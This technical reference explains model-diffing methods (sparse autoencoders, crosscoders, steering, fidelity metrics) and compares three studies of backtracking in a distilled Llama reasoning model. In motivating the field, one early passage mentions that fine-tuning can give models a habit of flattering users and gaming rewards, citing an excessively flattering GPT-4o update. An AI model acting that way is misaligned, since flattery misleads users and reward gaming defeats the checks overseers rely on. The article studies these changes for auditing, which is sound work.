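# When tests for new mechanisms in fine-tuned language models disagree

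## The question and the four tests

Model diffing compares a neural network's internal workings before and after further training. One of its central questions is whether that training gave a language model a new mechanism or changed how the model uses what it already had, and the tests for this often disagree. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found an internal signal that exists in both a reasoning model and the ordinary model it was trained from. When they strengthened the signal, the reasoning model more often stopped and tried another approach, but the ordinary model showed no such effect.

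Researchers will call the mechanism inherited if they look for the signal in the older model, but new if they try to make it work there.

### What fine-tuning changes

A model's weights are numbers that are set in training and stay fixed while the model runs. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights for each piece of text. Fine-tuning is further training that turns a general text predictor (the base model) into a more specialised one (the fine-tuned model). It changes the weights directly and the activations only as a result, and the two changes may occur in different layers. If fine-tuning alters only layer 5 of a 30-layer model, every later layer keeps its old weights but receives different input and so computes different output. If it alters only layer 20, the activations at layer 10 stay exactly the same on any given text, though the model now uses them differently.

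Chat tuning teaches a model to follow instructions and answer as an assistant, usually from example dialogues and human ratings. Distillation trains a model on text written by another, usually stronger, model. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for its own good attempts, such as correct answers to math problems. Developers use the last two methods to make reasoning models, which write many intermediate steps before they answer.

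Researchers have practical reasons to ask what fine-tuning adds to a model. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) points out that fine-tuning takes far less computation than the original training, so its effects should be fewer and easier to understand than the whole model. It adds that many worrying behaviours, such as flattering the user and gaming the reward, emerge during fine-tuning. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares studying these changes to code review, where a programmer reads only what changed since the last version. Comparing models' internals might also reveal faults that ordinary evaluations miss because their designers didn't think to look for them. The paper's hypothetical example is the excessive flattery in an April 2025 update of OpenAI's GPT-4o.

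For reasoning models, the question is as much about ability as safety. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) list the existing hypotheses: the models acquire new reasoning abilities, learn to structure their reasoning better, repurpose representations they already had, or simply benefit from the extra computation that a longer answer allows. If the base model already contains a mechanism, developers may be able to elicit it more cheaply than by training it from scratch, and an auditor can look for it before fine-tuning.

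### Directions, latents and dictionaries

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). At each token position it maintains a vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes it as the bottleneck through which earlier layers communicate with all later ones. In a small model the vector has one or two thousand entries. Most model-diffing methods work on the residual stream.

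A direction is a line in the space of activation vectors that researchers take to stand for one concept or signal. The further an activation extends along the line, the stronger the signal. Nearly all of this work assumes that concepts correspond to directions. A second assumption is that a model represents many more concepts than its residual stream has entries, using overlapping directions of which only a few are active at once. If so, nobody can read the concepts off individual entries, so researchers train a separate small network to disentangle them.

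The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a dictionary that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions:

$$\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i(x)\, d_i + b$$

Here $x$ is the original activation and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. Each $d_i$ is a learned direction, $f_i(x)$ is a non-negative number measuring how strongly that direction is active on this input, and $b$ is a constant offset. An encoder computes $f_i(x)$ from $x$, and a decoder holds the directions. The dictionary has many more entries than the residual stream has dimensions, but training forces nearly all the $f_i(x)$ to zero on any one input, either by penalising their size or by keeping only the few largest. A latent is one unit of the dictionary, with its activation value and decoder direction. Lieberum and colleagues prefer that word to "feature" because a learned unit may not match a concept that the model uses.

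A crosscoder is one dictionary for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, a note from the AI company Anthropic that they labelled as preliminary, designed it first to follow concepts across the layers of a single model and then applied the same construction to a base model and its fine-tuned version. Both models read the same text. The encoder combines their activations into a single value $f_i(x)$ for each latent, and two decoders rebuild the two activations:

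$$\hat{x}^{\text{base}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{x}^{\text{ft}} = \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i^{\text{ft}} + b^{\text{ft}}$$

Both models share a latent's activation value, so the latent is active in both reconstructions or in neither, but its direction and the direction's length can differ between the models. In the original design, training minimises the two reconstruction errors plus a penalty of $f_i(x)\,(\lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert)$ for every latent, where the double bars stand for a vector's length, or norm. Because the penalty grows with length, training shrinks a latent's base direction towards zero if the latent does nothing to rebuild the base model's activations. The lengths therefore carry information about which model has the concept.

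### What counts as a mechanism

The word "mechanism" covers several things that can change separately. For the purposes of this reference, a mechanism has three working parts:

- the representation, which is the direction that carries a signal;
- the trigger, which is the set of conditions that activate that direction;
- the readout, which is what later layers do with the signal.

A chat model that refuses to explain how to build a bomb might have a direction that represents dangerous requests. The trigger might be a user's message that makes such a request, and the readout might be a set of later layers that make an apology more likely. The base model might contain the same direction, but there crime reports would activate it, and the readout would make words typical of crime reports more likely. Fine-tuning could then produce refusals by changing the trigger and the readout without changing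 the representation.

This is a working definition, and the field has no standard one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes model diffing as still lacking established consensus and mature tools. Separating the trigger does have a precedent. Venhoff and colleagues distinguish reasoning mechanisms, the "what", from reasoning heuristics, the "when". Their mechanisms are individual operations, such as checking an intermediate result or setting a subgoal, and their heuristics determine where in the text each operation should start. In the three-part scheme, their "what" covers both representation and readout, and their "when" is the trigger.

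Reweighting leaves the representation, its readout and its activating conditions unchanged, but uses them more strongly or more often. For example, a fine-tuned model that writes longer answers will meet the same conditions more times per answer. Repurposing gives an existing representation a new readout. A new trigger activates an existing representation and readout under different conditions. A representation is new only if it is a direction that the base model lacks.

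Published work uses these words less strictly. Ward and colleagues call a direction "repurposed" when the fine-tuned model acts on it and the base model does not, which matches the definition above. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) uses "repurposes" for fine-tuning that shifts features to activate in different contexts or with different intensities. That is a change of trigger or a reweighting, so two papers that use the same word may be describing different changes.

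### SAE transfer

To run this test, researchers train an SAE on the base model, apply it unchanged to the fine-tuned model's activations and measure how well it reconstructs them. In *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models*, Kissane and colleagues (2024) used the base model's SAE to reconstruct an activation partway through the chat model, replaced the activation with that reconstruction, ran the remaining layers and measured how well the model still predicted the next token. They compared the result with that of an SAE trained on the chat model itself. If the base model's SAE does about as well, they take the two models' residual streams to be very similar.

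A poor score could come from the text rather than from fine-tuning, because chat transcripts differ from web pages. To separate the two effects, Galichin and colleagues applied the base SAE to the base model on ordinary text, then to the base model on chat data, and finally to the chat model on chat data. The first change isolates the effect of the text, and the second isolates the effect of fine-tuning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related procedure, stage-wise diffing, in which researchers keep training the base dictionary as they vary the data and the model separately. They attribute to fine-tuning only the latents that appear when they use both the fine-tuned model and the fine-tuning data.

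If the base dictionary transfers well to the fine-tuned model, that is evidence of inheritance. The base model's directions are enough to describe the fine-tuned model, so fine-tuning has presumably recombined old concepts. Poor transfer, after controlling for the data, is evidence of directions that the base dictionary lacks. Either way, the score is evidence about the model's representations as a whole, because it averages over everything the residual stream carries.

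The same borrowed dictionary can also give information about triggers. Lindsey and colleagues suggest running one prompt through both models and listing the latents that are active only in the fine-tuned model. The list shows where the fine-tuned model uses an old concept in a new context, a change that Galichin and colleagues call feature drift. Reconstruction can still be excellent when this happens, because the score does not depend on which latents produce the reconstruction.

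### Relative decoder norm

The crosscoder yields a verdict for each latent. Jiralerspong and Bricken give the usual measure, a latent's share of the two decoder lengths:

$$R_i = \frac{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert}{\lVert d_i^{\text{ft}}\rVert + \lVert d_i^{\text{base}}\rVert}$$

A value near 0.5 means that both models use the latent about equally, so researchers read it as shared and therefore inherited from the base model. A value near 1 means that the base model's direction for the latent has almost vanished, so they read the latent as new in the fine-tuned model. A value near 0 means that only the base model has the latent, presumably because fine-tuning removed it.

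Papers do not all use the same scale. Minder and colleagues divide the difference between the two norms by the larger one and rescale the result to run from 0 to 1. The two measures agree at 0, 0.5 and 1 but differ in between. For a latent with a norm of 3 in the fine-tuned model and 1 in the base model, the share is 0.75 and the rescaled difference is about 0.83. Minder and colleagues count a latent as chat-only from 0.9 upwards, and a latent at that threshold has a share of only about 0.83. Readers therefore need the formula to interpret a cutoff, because the same latent can look exclusive to one model in one paper and only stronger in that model in another.

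Norms concern the representation. They cannot detect a change of trigger, because the two models share each latent's activation value by construction, and they contain no information about what later layers do. Lindsey and colleagues also compared the two directions of each shared latent. They suspect that a latent with similar norms but badly aligned directions marks a concept that the fine-tuned model uses in a new way, but they did not investigate this in depth. The norms also depend on how the dictionary was built, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that an apparent difference between models can come partly from the dictionary's training.

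### Causal transplant

SAE transfer and decoder norms both judge the two models by how well a learned dictionary fits their activations. In a causal transplant, researchers take something from one model, put it into the other and watch the behaviour. The simplest thing to move is a direction. Ward and colleagues computed theirs by averaging the activations at positions shortly before the behaviour of interest and subtracting the average over all the positions they sampled. Steering adds such a direction $v$ to a model's activations, with a chosen strength $\alpha$. Ablation removes whatever the activation already contains along it:

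$$x \leftarrow x + \alpha v \quad \text{(steering)}, \qquad x \leftarrow x - (v \cdot x)\, v \quad \text{(ablation, with } v \text{ of length 1)}$$

Researchers can also move a complete activation, a technique called activation patching, or exchange whole layers. A base model and its fine-tuned version share an architecture and a starting point, so researchers can usually move vectors between them unchanged. For unrelated models, they first need to learn a map between the activation spaces, which is called *model stitching*. *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) sets out the inference that if a sufficiently simple map connects two models, they encode information similarly. Dumas and colleagues use the same term for swapping layers.

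What a transplant shows depends on which model receives it. If a direction computed from the base model's activations produces the behaviour in the fine-tuned model, the base model already had the representation, and the verdict is "inherited". If a direction that works in the fine-tuned model has no effect in the base model, the verdict is "new". The new part is the readout, because the signal was present in the base model's activations but the later layers did not use it. If the direction does produce the behaviour in the base model, the readout is inherited too. None of these transplants tests the trigger, because the experimenter supplies the signal directly and bypasses the conditions that would normally activate it.

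Ablation removes a direction from the fine-tuned model. If this abolishes the behaviour, the behaviour now depends on that direction, but the result doesn't show where the direction came from.

### Fidelity metrics

A fidelity metric scores how much of the original is preserved when researchers replace part of a model with a reconstruction or build a hybrid of two models. When the hybrid consists of inherited parts, the metric is itself a test. Other tests, SAE transfer in particular, also use fidelity metrics to score their results, so two studies can disagree only because they used different metrics. Three fidelity metrics are easy to confuse.

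Unexplained variance compares activations with their reconstructions and goes no further:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \hat{x}_j\rVert^2}{\sum_j \lVert x_j - \bar{x}\rVert^2}$$

The sums run over a set of activations, and $\bar{x}$ is their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and a dictionary that always outputs the average scores 1. Some papers report explained variance, which *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) defines as one minus this quantity. Lieberum and colleagues note that the measure does not account for how an error affects the rest of the computation. A large error along a direction that no later layer uses raises the unexplained variance without changing the model's output, while a small error along a direction that later layers are sensitive to can change the output a great deal.

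Language-model loss recovered takes those effects into account. Cross-entropy loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token, lower being better. Researchers record it in the intact model, then with the SAE's reconstruction spliced in, then with the activation set to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{L_{\text{SAE}} - L_{\text{intact}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{intact}}}$$

This is the formula in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). Perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that outputs only zeros scores 0%. The zero baseline makes it easy to score high in the residual stream, because zeroing the activation there cuts later layers off from nearly everything computed so far. If the loss is 2 with the original activation, 12 with the activation zeroed, and 2.5 with the SAE, the SAE has recovered 95% of the loss, yet the model predicts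 text noticeably worse than before. Lieberum and colleagues instead report the increase in loss, here 0.5, which they call delta LM loss. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for these dictionaries, treats a good balance between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for a good SAE.

Behaviour recovered measures how far a hybrid has moved from the base model towards the fine-tuned one. With accuracy as the behaviour, the score is the gap recovered:

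$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{base}}}{A_{\text{ft}} - A_{\text{base}}}$$

If the base model solves 40% of a set of problems, the fine-tuned model 80% and the hybrid 70%, the hybrid has closed three quarters of the gap. In the hybrid of Venhoff and colleagues, the base model generates the text, directions optimised in the base model induce the reasoning steps, and a classifier from the reasoning model determines when to apply those directions. Minder and colleagues build their hybrid within a single pass through the network, adding the chat model's directions for a chosen set of latents to the base model's activation and sending the result through the chat model's later layers. They measure behaviour by the KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Their recovery score is the fraction by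 which adding the latents reduces the divergence obtained with the base activation alone.

These metrics differ most in which baseline scores zero. For explained variance the baseline is the average activation, and for loss recovered it is an activation set to zero. Only behaviour recovered uses the base model as its baseline, so only it measures how much of the difference between the two models a dictionary captures, while the others measure how well the dictionary reproduces one of them. If fine-tuning accounts for 3% of the variance in the activations, a dictionary can explain 95% of the variance and still miss everything fine-tuning changed.

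High recovery of a behaviour from inherited parts is evidence that those parts were already sufficient. Low recovery is harder to interpret. Venhoff and colleagues take it to mean that the fine-tuned model learned something their hybrid cannot represent, which might be a new mechanism or an old one that the hybrid reproduces badly. The method also determines which parts are tested. Their hybrid borrows its trigger from the reasoning model, so a high score is evidence that the representation and readout were inherited, but the trigger still counts as something training added. Minder and colleagues keep the chat model's later layers, and therefore its readout, so their score tests the latents they add.

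The table sets each test against the verdicts it can return.

| Test | Counts as inherited | Counts as new | Part of the mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE transfer | The base SAE reconstructs the fine-tuned model about as well as a native SAE | Reconstruction is clearly worse on the same data | Representation; also trigger, if one compares which latents are active |
| Relative decoder norm | Share near 0.5 | Share near 1 | Representation |
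| Causal transplant, base direction into fine-tuned model | The behaviour appears | No verdict: a failure has several possible causes | Representation |
| Causal transplant, working direction into base model | The behaviour appears | Nothing happens | Readout |
| Behaviour recovered by a hybrid | The hybrid closes most of the gap | The hybrid closes little of it, if its construction is sound | Whichever parts come from the base model |

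## A distilled Llama model: a shared backtracking direction that only one model acts on

Llama-3.1-8B is Meta's 8-billion-parameter base model. The AI company DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B by training Llama-3.1-8B further on reasoning text from its own much larger model, R1. The distilled model often stops in the middle of a solution, writes "Wait" and tries another approach, which researchers call backtracking.

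Three papers on this pair of models reach different conclusions about what distillation changed. Ward and colleagues concluded that distillation repurposed a representation the base model already had. Venhoff and colleagues, in the ICML 2026 version of their paper, could rebuild almost none of the distilled model's advantage from the base model's parts, and concluded that distillation changes the reasoning mechanisms themselves. Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, sorted the latents that influence the word "wait" into shared and new, and found many of both. The groups overlap, with Neel Nanda an author of all three papers and Constantin Venhoff of two.

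### A direction taken from the base model

To find the backtracking direction, Ward and colleagues had the distilled model answer 300 prompts in ten categories and used GPT-4o to mark the sentences in which the distilled model backtracked. They then ran both models on these answers and recorded activations at layer 10 of 32. They subtracted average activations within each model to get one "base-derived" and one "reasoning-derived" vector.

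They took the activations from 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking began, usually around the start of the previous sentence. A vector computed at the word "Wait" might encode little more than that word, but an earlier one can capture something that leads up to it. Vectors from the earlier window also caused more backtracking than vectors from the backtracking position.

The cosine between the two vectors is about 0.74, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream would almost always have a cosine within a few hundredths of zero. But this is a weak baseline, because two closely related models that read identical text should produce similar averages for almost any contrast. The cosine alone is therefore modest evidence that the models share a backtracking signal.

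The steering results are stronger evidence. When Ward and colleagues added the base-derived vector to the distilled model's activations, the model backtracked much more, an effect comparable to that of the reasoning-derived vector. They repeated this with vectors from every layer and found both kinds most effective around layer 10. Neither vector caused any backtracking in the base model.

The "base-derived" direction comes from the base model's activations as it read text that the distilled model had written. The experiment therefore shows that the base model represents something distinctive when it reads such text, but not that it would activate this representation while writing its own answers.

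### Controls, and what the direction encodes

Almost any disturbance might make a reasoning model backtrack, so Ward and colleagues also steered the distilled model in five other ways: they added its average activation, added random noise, scaled up the existing activation, and added vectors from sentences that made deductions or set up the problem. All five caused clearly less backtracking than the base-derived vector. With random noise, however, the researchers observed informally that the model backtracked more often while its text stayed coherent. The distilled model may therefore generally tend to write "Wait" when its activations are unusual, which could account for some of the vector's effect.

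A vector could also cause backtracking trivially, by raising the score of the word "Wait". To check this, Ward and colleagues used the logit lens, which multiplies a vector by the matrix that turns the model's final activations into a score for every token. The base-derived vector from layer 10 did not raise the scores of "wait" or "but". Some vectors from later layers did, but they were worse at causing backtracking. The layer-10 direction therefore probably represents something more abstract, which the distilled model's later layers convert into backtracking.

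Nobody has identified what that is. Ward and colleagues measured how strongly the direction was active at each token of ordinary reasoning text, hoping to find a signal that rises before each "Wait". The direction was active across much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked when it was absent. They suggest that it is one of several signals that act together, which would also explain why steering works at moderate strengths but not at small ones. A signal that is active across so much of the text can't determine by itself when the model backtracks, so this direction is at most part of the representation and reveals little about the trigger.

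All the steering results depend on a simple measure of backtracking, the share of words that are "wait" or "hmm". Ward and colleagues compared this keyword detection with GPT-4o's labels. In unsteered text, GPT-4o labelled 63% of the keyword-flagged sentences as backtracking, and the keywords caught 65% of the sentences that GPT-4o labelled that way. At the two highest steering strengths in the comparison, GPT-4o labelled only 48% of the flagged sentences as backtracking. The researchers themselves judged about 83% of flagged sentences to be real backtracking, and found that GPT-4o sometimes labelled backtracking as an expression of uncertainty. The measure is good enough to establish a large effect in the distilled model, but it is less suited to proving that the base model never backtracks, because a base model might reconsider in different words.

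### Constructive model diffing

Venhoff and colleagues took the opposite approach. Their method, constructive model diffing, starts with the base model and, in four steps, builds it up into the hybrid introduced earlier.

1. **Sort the reasoning into categories.** The researchers collect about 430,000 sentences from the reasoning model's answers to 12,102 exam questions, average the activations within each sentence, and train a very small SAE on the averages. An ordinary SAE has thousands of latents, but this one has between 5 and 50, and at most three can be active for a sentence. Each latent therefore acts as a category of reasoning step. Another language model reads example sentences and writes a title and description for each category.
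2. **Find where the models differ.** The base model reads the reasoning model's answers to 9,794 training questions. Wherever its top prediction differs from the token that the reasoning model wrote, the researchers record a disagreement, and the SAE assigns it a category from the reasoning model's activation.
3. **Train a vector for each category.** At each disagreement the researchers add a vector to the base model's activation, and adjust the vectors until the base model becomes more likely to write the reasoning model's next token.
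4. **Let the reasoning model choose when to steer.** The base model generates a new answer. The reasoning model processes the same text, and at positions of disagreement the SAE selects a category, whose vector is then added to the base model's activation.

At position $p$, with category $c$, the steering has the form

$$h_p \leftarrow h_p + \alpha(h_p, c)\, v_c$$

Here $h_p$ is the base model's activation, $v_c$ is the vector for the category, and $\alpha$ is the strength, which a small separate network predicts from $h_p$. Results vary between training runs, so the researchers train three sets of vectors for each pair and keep the set that recovers the largest share of the gap on 788 held-out questions.

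For the distilled Llama model, the SAE produced 15 categories, including recalling formulas, restating the question, arithmetic and expressing uncertainty. The category closest to Ward and colleagues' backtracking is "Self-Checking", which covers sentences that open with "Wait" or "Hold on" and question an earlier step.

### Reinforcement learning and distillation

The hybrid failed on this pair. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, the base model solved 45.6%, the distilled model 94.3% and the hybrid 44.0%. On the harder competition problems of MATH500, they solved 32.3%, 94.0% and 33.1%, respectively. On 1,000 other problems from Hendrycks-MATH, the collection MATH500 comes from, the hybrid solved 26.6% and the base model 30.2%. A negative share in the table means steering made the base model worse.

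| Base model | Reasoning model | Further training | Gap recovered, GSM8K | MATH500 | Hendrycks-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | −3.4% | 1.2% | −5.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | R1-Distill-1.5B | Distillation | −3.0% | 5.7% | −8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 31.8% | 14.8% | 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Supervised, then reinforcement learning | 29.1% | 14.3% | 16.3% |
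| Qwen2.5-1.5B | ORZ-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 71.3% | 82.7% | 88.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | Reinforcement learning | 93.6% | 59.8% | 49.2% |

ORZ (Open-Reasoner-Zero) is a family of models trained by reinforcement learning directly from Qwen2.5 base models. Across the three benchmarks, the hybrids for the four ORZ models recover about 76% of the gap on average. Those for the four distilled models average about 8%, or 11% if QwQ-32B is included.

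Venhoff and colleagues explain the contrast by what each kind of training rewards. Distillation makes a model imitate a teacher whose reasoning steps it may not be able to perform, so its mechanisms have to change. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, so it mostly strengthens what the model can already do and teaches it when to do it. Recovery also rises with size among the distilled models, and the researchers suggest this is because larger base models can already use more of the teacher's methods.

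The three rows for Qwen2.5-32B make the best comparison because they share a base model and procedure, and all three reasoning models score above 95% on every benchmark. The hybrid recovers 94% of the gap on GSM8K for the model trained by reinforcement learning and 32% for the distilled one. But Llama-3.1-8B appears in only one pair, and all four models trained by reinforcement learning come from Qwen2.5, so the Llama result could reflect the model's family or size as well as distillation.

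Even for reinforcement learning, the 7B and 32B hybrids recover only 49% to 60% of the gap on the two harder benchmarks, which leaves much of it unexplained. Some of the highest shares come from the smallest model, whose gap on MATH500 is only nine percentage points. Its hybrid recovers 107% of the gap on Hendrycks-MATH, scoring 39.2% against the reasoning model's 38.5%. A difference that small means little, because the hybrids always output their most likely token while the reasoning models sample with some randomness.

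Venhoff and colleagues tested the construction by disabling parts of it in two pairs, ORZ-1.5B and ORZ-32B. The complete hybrids recover about 77% of the gap on GSM8K and MATH500 combined.

- When they applied the vector of a randomly chosen category, recovery fell to between 20% and 28%.
- When they replaced the trained vectors with random directions of the same length, the hybrids did worse than the base models, at −28% for the small pair and −13% for the large one.
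- When they randomised both the directions and the categories, leaving only the trained strengths intact, recovery was −8% and −1%.
- When they steered at random positions, recovery was −8% for the small pair and 28% for the large one.

For these two pairs, the trained directions are essential, and the choice of category and position matters. The researchers ran no such tests on a distilled pair, where there was little recovery to remove, so the tests can't show whether the vectors for the Llama pair had learned anything useful.

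### How the conclusion changed between versions

The October 2025 version of the paper drew a different conclusion about distilled models. It claimed that base models already have the reasoning mechanisms and that later training mainly teaches when to use them. Its hybrids recovered up to 91% of the gap. It also claimed that base models can perform each reasoning behaviour when researchers add the right vector. For Llama-3.1-8B, this last claim contradicted Ward and colleagues, who could not make the base model backtrack.

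The evidence in that version came from four distilled models and QwQ-32B, the only model it described as trained directly by reinforcement learning. The ICML version classes QwQ-32B as trained by a mixture of supervised training and reinforcement learning, and the model's results resemble those of the distilled models. The general claim about reinforcement learning therefore had very little evidence until Venhoff and colleagues added the ORZ models. The ICML version keeps the claim for reinforcement learning and withdraws it for distillation. The table gives the GSM8K results from both versions.

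| Reasoning model | October 2025: base → hybrid → reasoning | Gap recovered | ICML 2026: base → hybrid → reasoning | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 83.8 → 80.8 → 80.8 | 0.0% | 74.0 → 73.5 → 90.8 | −3.0% |
| R1-Distill-8B (Llama) | 37.8 → 63.4 → 83.4 | 56.1% | 45.6 → 44.0 → 94.3 | −3.4% |
| R1-Distill-14B | 90.8 → 93.0 → 94.2 | 64.7% | 77.3 → 81.7 → 97.2 | 22.2% |
| R1-Distill-32B | 92.6 → 94.4 → 94.8 | 81.8% | 69.4 → 78.4 → 97.6 | 31.8% |
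| QwQ-32B | 92.6 → 94.8 → 96.4 | 57.9% | 69.7 → 77.9 → 97.9 | 29.1% |

Several of the earlier percentages are based on tiny differences. The 81.8% for R1-Distill-32B was a gain of 1.8 percentage points out of a possible 2.2. For the smallest pair, the reasoning model scored below its base model, so there was no gap to recover. In the later evaluation, the Qwen base models scored much lower, so the gap is larger. The hybrid for R1-Distill-32B gained nine points there, which is a bigger improvement than before but a much smaller share of the gap.

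For the Llama pair, however, the gap was over 45 points in both versions, so a small denominator can't explain the fall from 56% to −3%. The hybrid lost almost 20 points after Venhoff and colleagues changed how they built it. In the October version, they trained the vectors on the sentences that most strongly activated each category, and added a general "bias" vector to capture features common to all the reasoning model's text, such as writing in the first person. In the ICML version, they trained the vectors at the positions of disagreement, with a learned strength, and used no bias vector. The bias vector may have produced much of the earlier gain, since a general push towards working through a problem could help a weak base model without inducing any particular reasoning step. The published scores don't separate its effect from that of the category vectors.

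### What a crosscoder finds before "wait"

Troitskii and colleagues looked for the latents that affect whether the distilled model writes "wait". They trained a crosscoder with 32,768 latents on the activations of both models after layer 15, using the original design with a penalty on decoder length. They then took 620 answers, cut each off just before its first "wait", and estimated how much the probability of that word would fall if they set each latent to zero. Doing this exactly would have required a separate run of the model for every latent and every answer, so they used a linear approximation:

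$$\hat m_i = f_i(x)\,\left(d_i^{\text{ft}} \cdot \nabla_x M\right)$$

$M$ is the total probability that the distilled model assigns to the spellings of "wait", and $\nabla_x M$ describes how that probability responds to a small change in the activation. A latent scores high if it is strongly active and its direction makes "wait" more likely. Troitskii and colleagues kept the 50 latents that most promote the word and the 50 that most suppress it.

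Judged by relative decoder norm, many latents in each group are shared between the base and distilled models. Only the suppressing group contains latents exclusive to the base model, and it also contains more latents exclusive to the distilled model than the promoting group does. Troitskii and colleagues infer that reasoning training allocates many new latents to suppressing "wait" as well as to promoting it.

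They also ask readers to take the classification "with a grain of salt", because Minder and colleagues had shown that crosscoders of this type sometimes label shared latents as exclusive. Their own result also suggests that some labels are only approximate. The attribution score multiplies by the latent's direction in the distilled model, which should have almost no length if the latent belongs to the base model alone. Such a latent should hardly influence the distilled model's output, yet latents labeled as base-only appear among the 50 strongest suppressors.

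Troitskii and colleagues' crosscoder result is compatible with a shared backtracking representation, but it can't confirm that Ward and colleagues' direction is among the shared latents. Ward and colleagues used layer 10 and a window many tokens before the backtracking, while the crosscoder study used layer 15 and the token immediately before "wait". Troitskii and colleagues also steered only the distilled model, so their experiments don't show whether steering any of the shared latents would affect the base model.

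In the distilled model, the latents did influence reasoning. Troitskii and colleagues steered with each of the 100 latents at ten strengths on a single problem, which asked for three primes that add up to 100. Adding promoting latents often made the model repeat "wait" until the text broke down, and subtracting them removed the word. Many suppressing latents had more varied effects. Some made the model return to its first approach or express uncertainty, and others made it end its answer.

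### Counting words and solving problems

The studies disagree partly because Ward and colleagues counted "wait" and "hmm", while Venhoff and colleagues counted correct answers. A model can write "wait" more often without reasoning any better, so a change in the word count is a poor guide to a change in accuracy. Troitskii and colleagues provide an example from the same distilled model. They steered it with four latents, one at a time, on 100 MATH500 problems, of which it had solved 81 without steering. One latent that promotes "wait" made the answers 45% longer and reduced accuracy to 61%. Three that suppress the word made the answers 21% to 39% longer but left accuracy between 79% and 84%.

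The accuracy test hardly tests backtracking. When Venhoff and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B, the three most frequent categories were restating the question and two kinds of calculation. Together they made up about 60% of the steered positions on both GSM8K and MATH500. "Self-Checking" was not among them, so it accounted for at most 12% of steered positions on GSM8K and 18% on MATH500. The hybrid might have failed because its arithmetic vectors were useless, even if its self-checking vector worked perfectly.

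There is also some evidence that a keyword count can miss backtracking in a base model. Venhoff and colleagues print an answer from Qwen2.5-32B, steered with vectors for ORZ-32B, to a problem whose correct answer is 17. The model first gets 1, writes that this seems to be an underestimate, goes on to check the constraints by hand, tries other values and reaches 17. This is backtracking by any ordinary definition, but the passage where it happens contains neither "wait" nor "hmm". If Llama-3.1-8B backtracked in this way when Ward and colleagues steered it, their keyword count would have missed it. Having a human or GPT-4o judge the steered base model's text could settle this.

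Because of these differences, the two papers' numbers can't directly contradict each other. But the differences don't explain the hybrid's near-zero score, which covers everything the distilled model does better, including backtracking.

### Information from the reasoning model

The hybrid's trigger comes from the reasoning model, and its vectors and steering strengths come from training on that model's next tokens. Some of what looks like the base model's ability could therefore have come from the reasoning model.

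Venhoff and colleagues acknowledge that the reasoning model influences the strength of the steering as well as its timing, but point out that the strength only scales a direction the SAE has already selected. They also argue that steering is too sparse to determine the answers, since the ORZ hybrids receive a vector at about 5% to 12% of their tokens and each vector comes from a set of only a handful. This argument is convincing for answers, because the same vectors are used for every problem and so can't contain the solution to a particular one. It is less convincing for general skills, because training a vector to reproduce another model's text is itself a small form of fine-tuning, and even a little fine-tuning can have a large effect. In another study they cite, adapters of the smallest possible rank, which alter very few of a model's parameters, recovered 73% to 90% of reasoning performance.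 That result could mean that the ability was already there or that a few parameters are enough to add it.

Leakage weakens the case for inheritance in the models trained by reinforcement learning. But it strengthens the evidence against inheritance in the distilled Llama model, because leakage can only help the hybrid and so can't explain a score near zero. The base model received vectors fitted to the distilled model's own text, applied wherever the distilled model indicated, and still solved no more problems than it did without them.

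### Vectors that may not have worked

A low score can also mean that training failed to find good vectors. Venhoff and colleagues name this as a limitation, and their experiments don't rule it out.

There are specific reasons to take this seriously for the Llama pair. Its average steering strength $\alpha$ was only about 0.25, compared with 0.7 to 11 for the other eight pairs. The size of the push also depends on the length of the category vector, so a small $\alpha$ doesn't prove that the steering was weak. The October version's hybrid used different vectors and gained 25 points on GSM8K with the same two models. Whatever produced that gain, it is evidence that steering can improve Llama-3.1-8B's answers considerably and that the later procedure missed a way to do it.

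However, the same procedure worked well on Qwen2.5-32B when the target was ORZ-32B, and much less well when the target was R1-Distill-32B. The optimiser therefore doesn't fail in general, though it may still work less well for distilled models. The vectors for ORZ-32B also reached a lower training loss than those for R1-Distill-32B, meaning they reproduced the target model's tokens better. Venhoff and colleagues take this as a sign that distillation introduced operations the base model can't perform. It could also mean that R1's writing style differs more from the base model's, so a few vectors can't reproduce it even where the underlying reasoning is the same.

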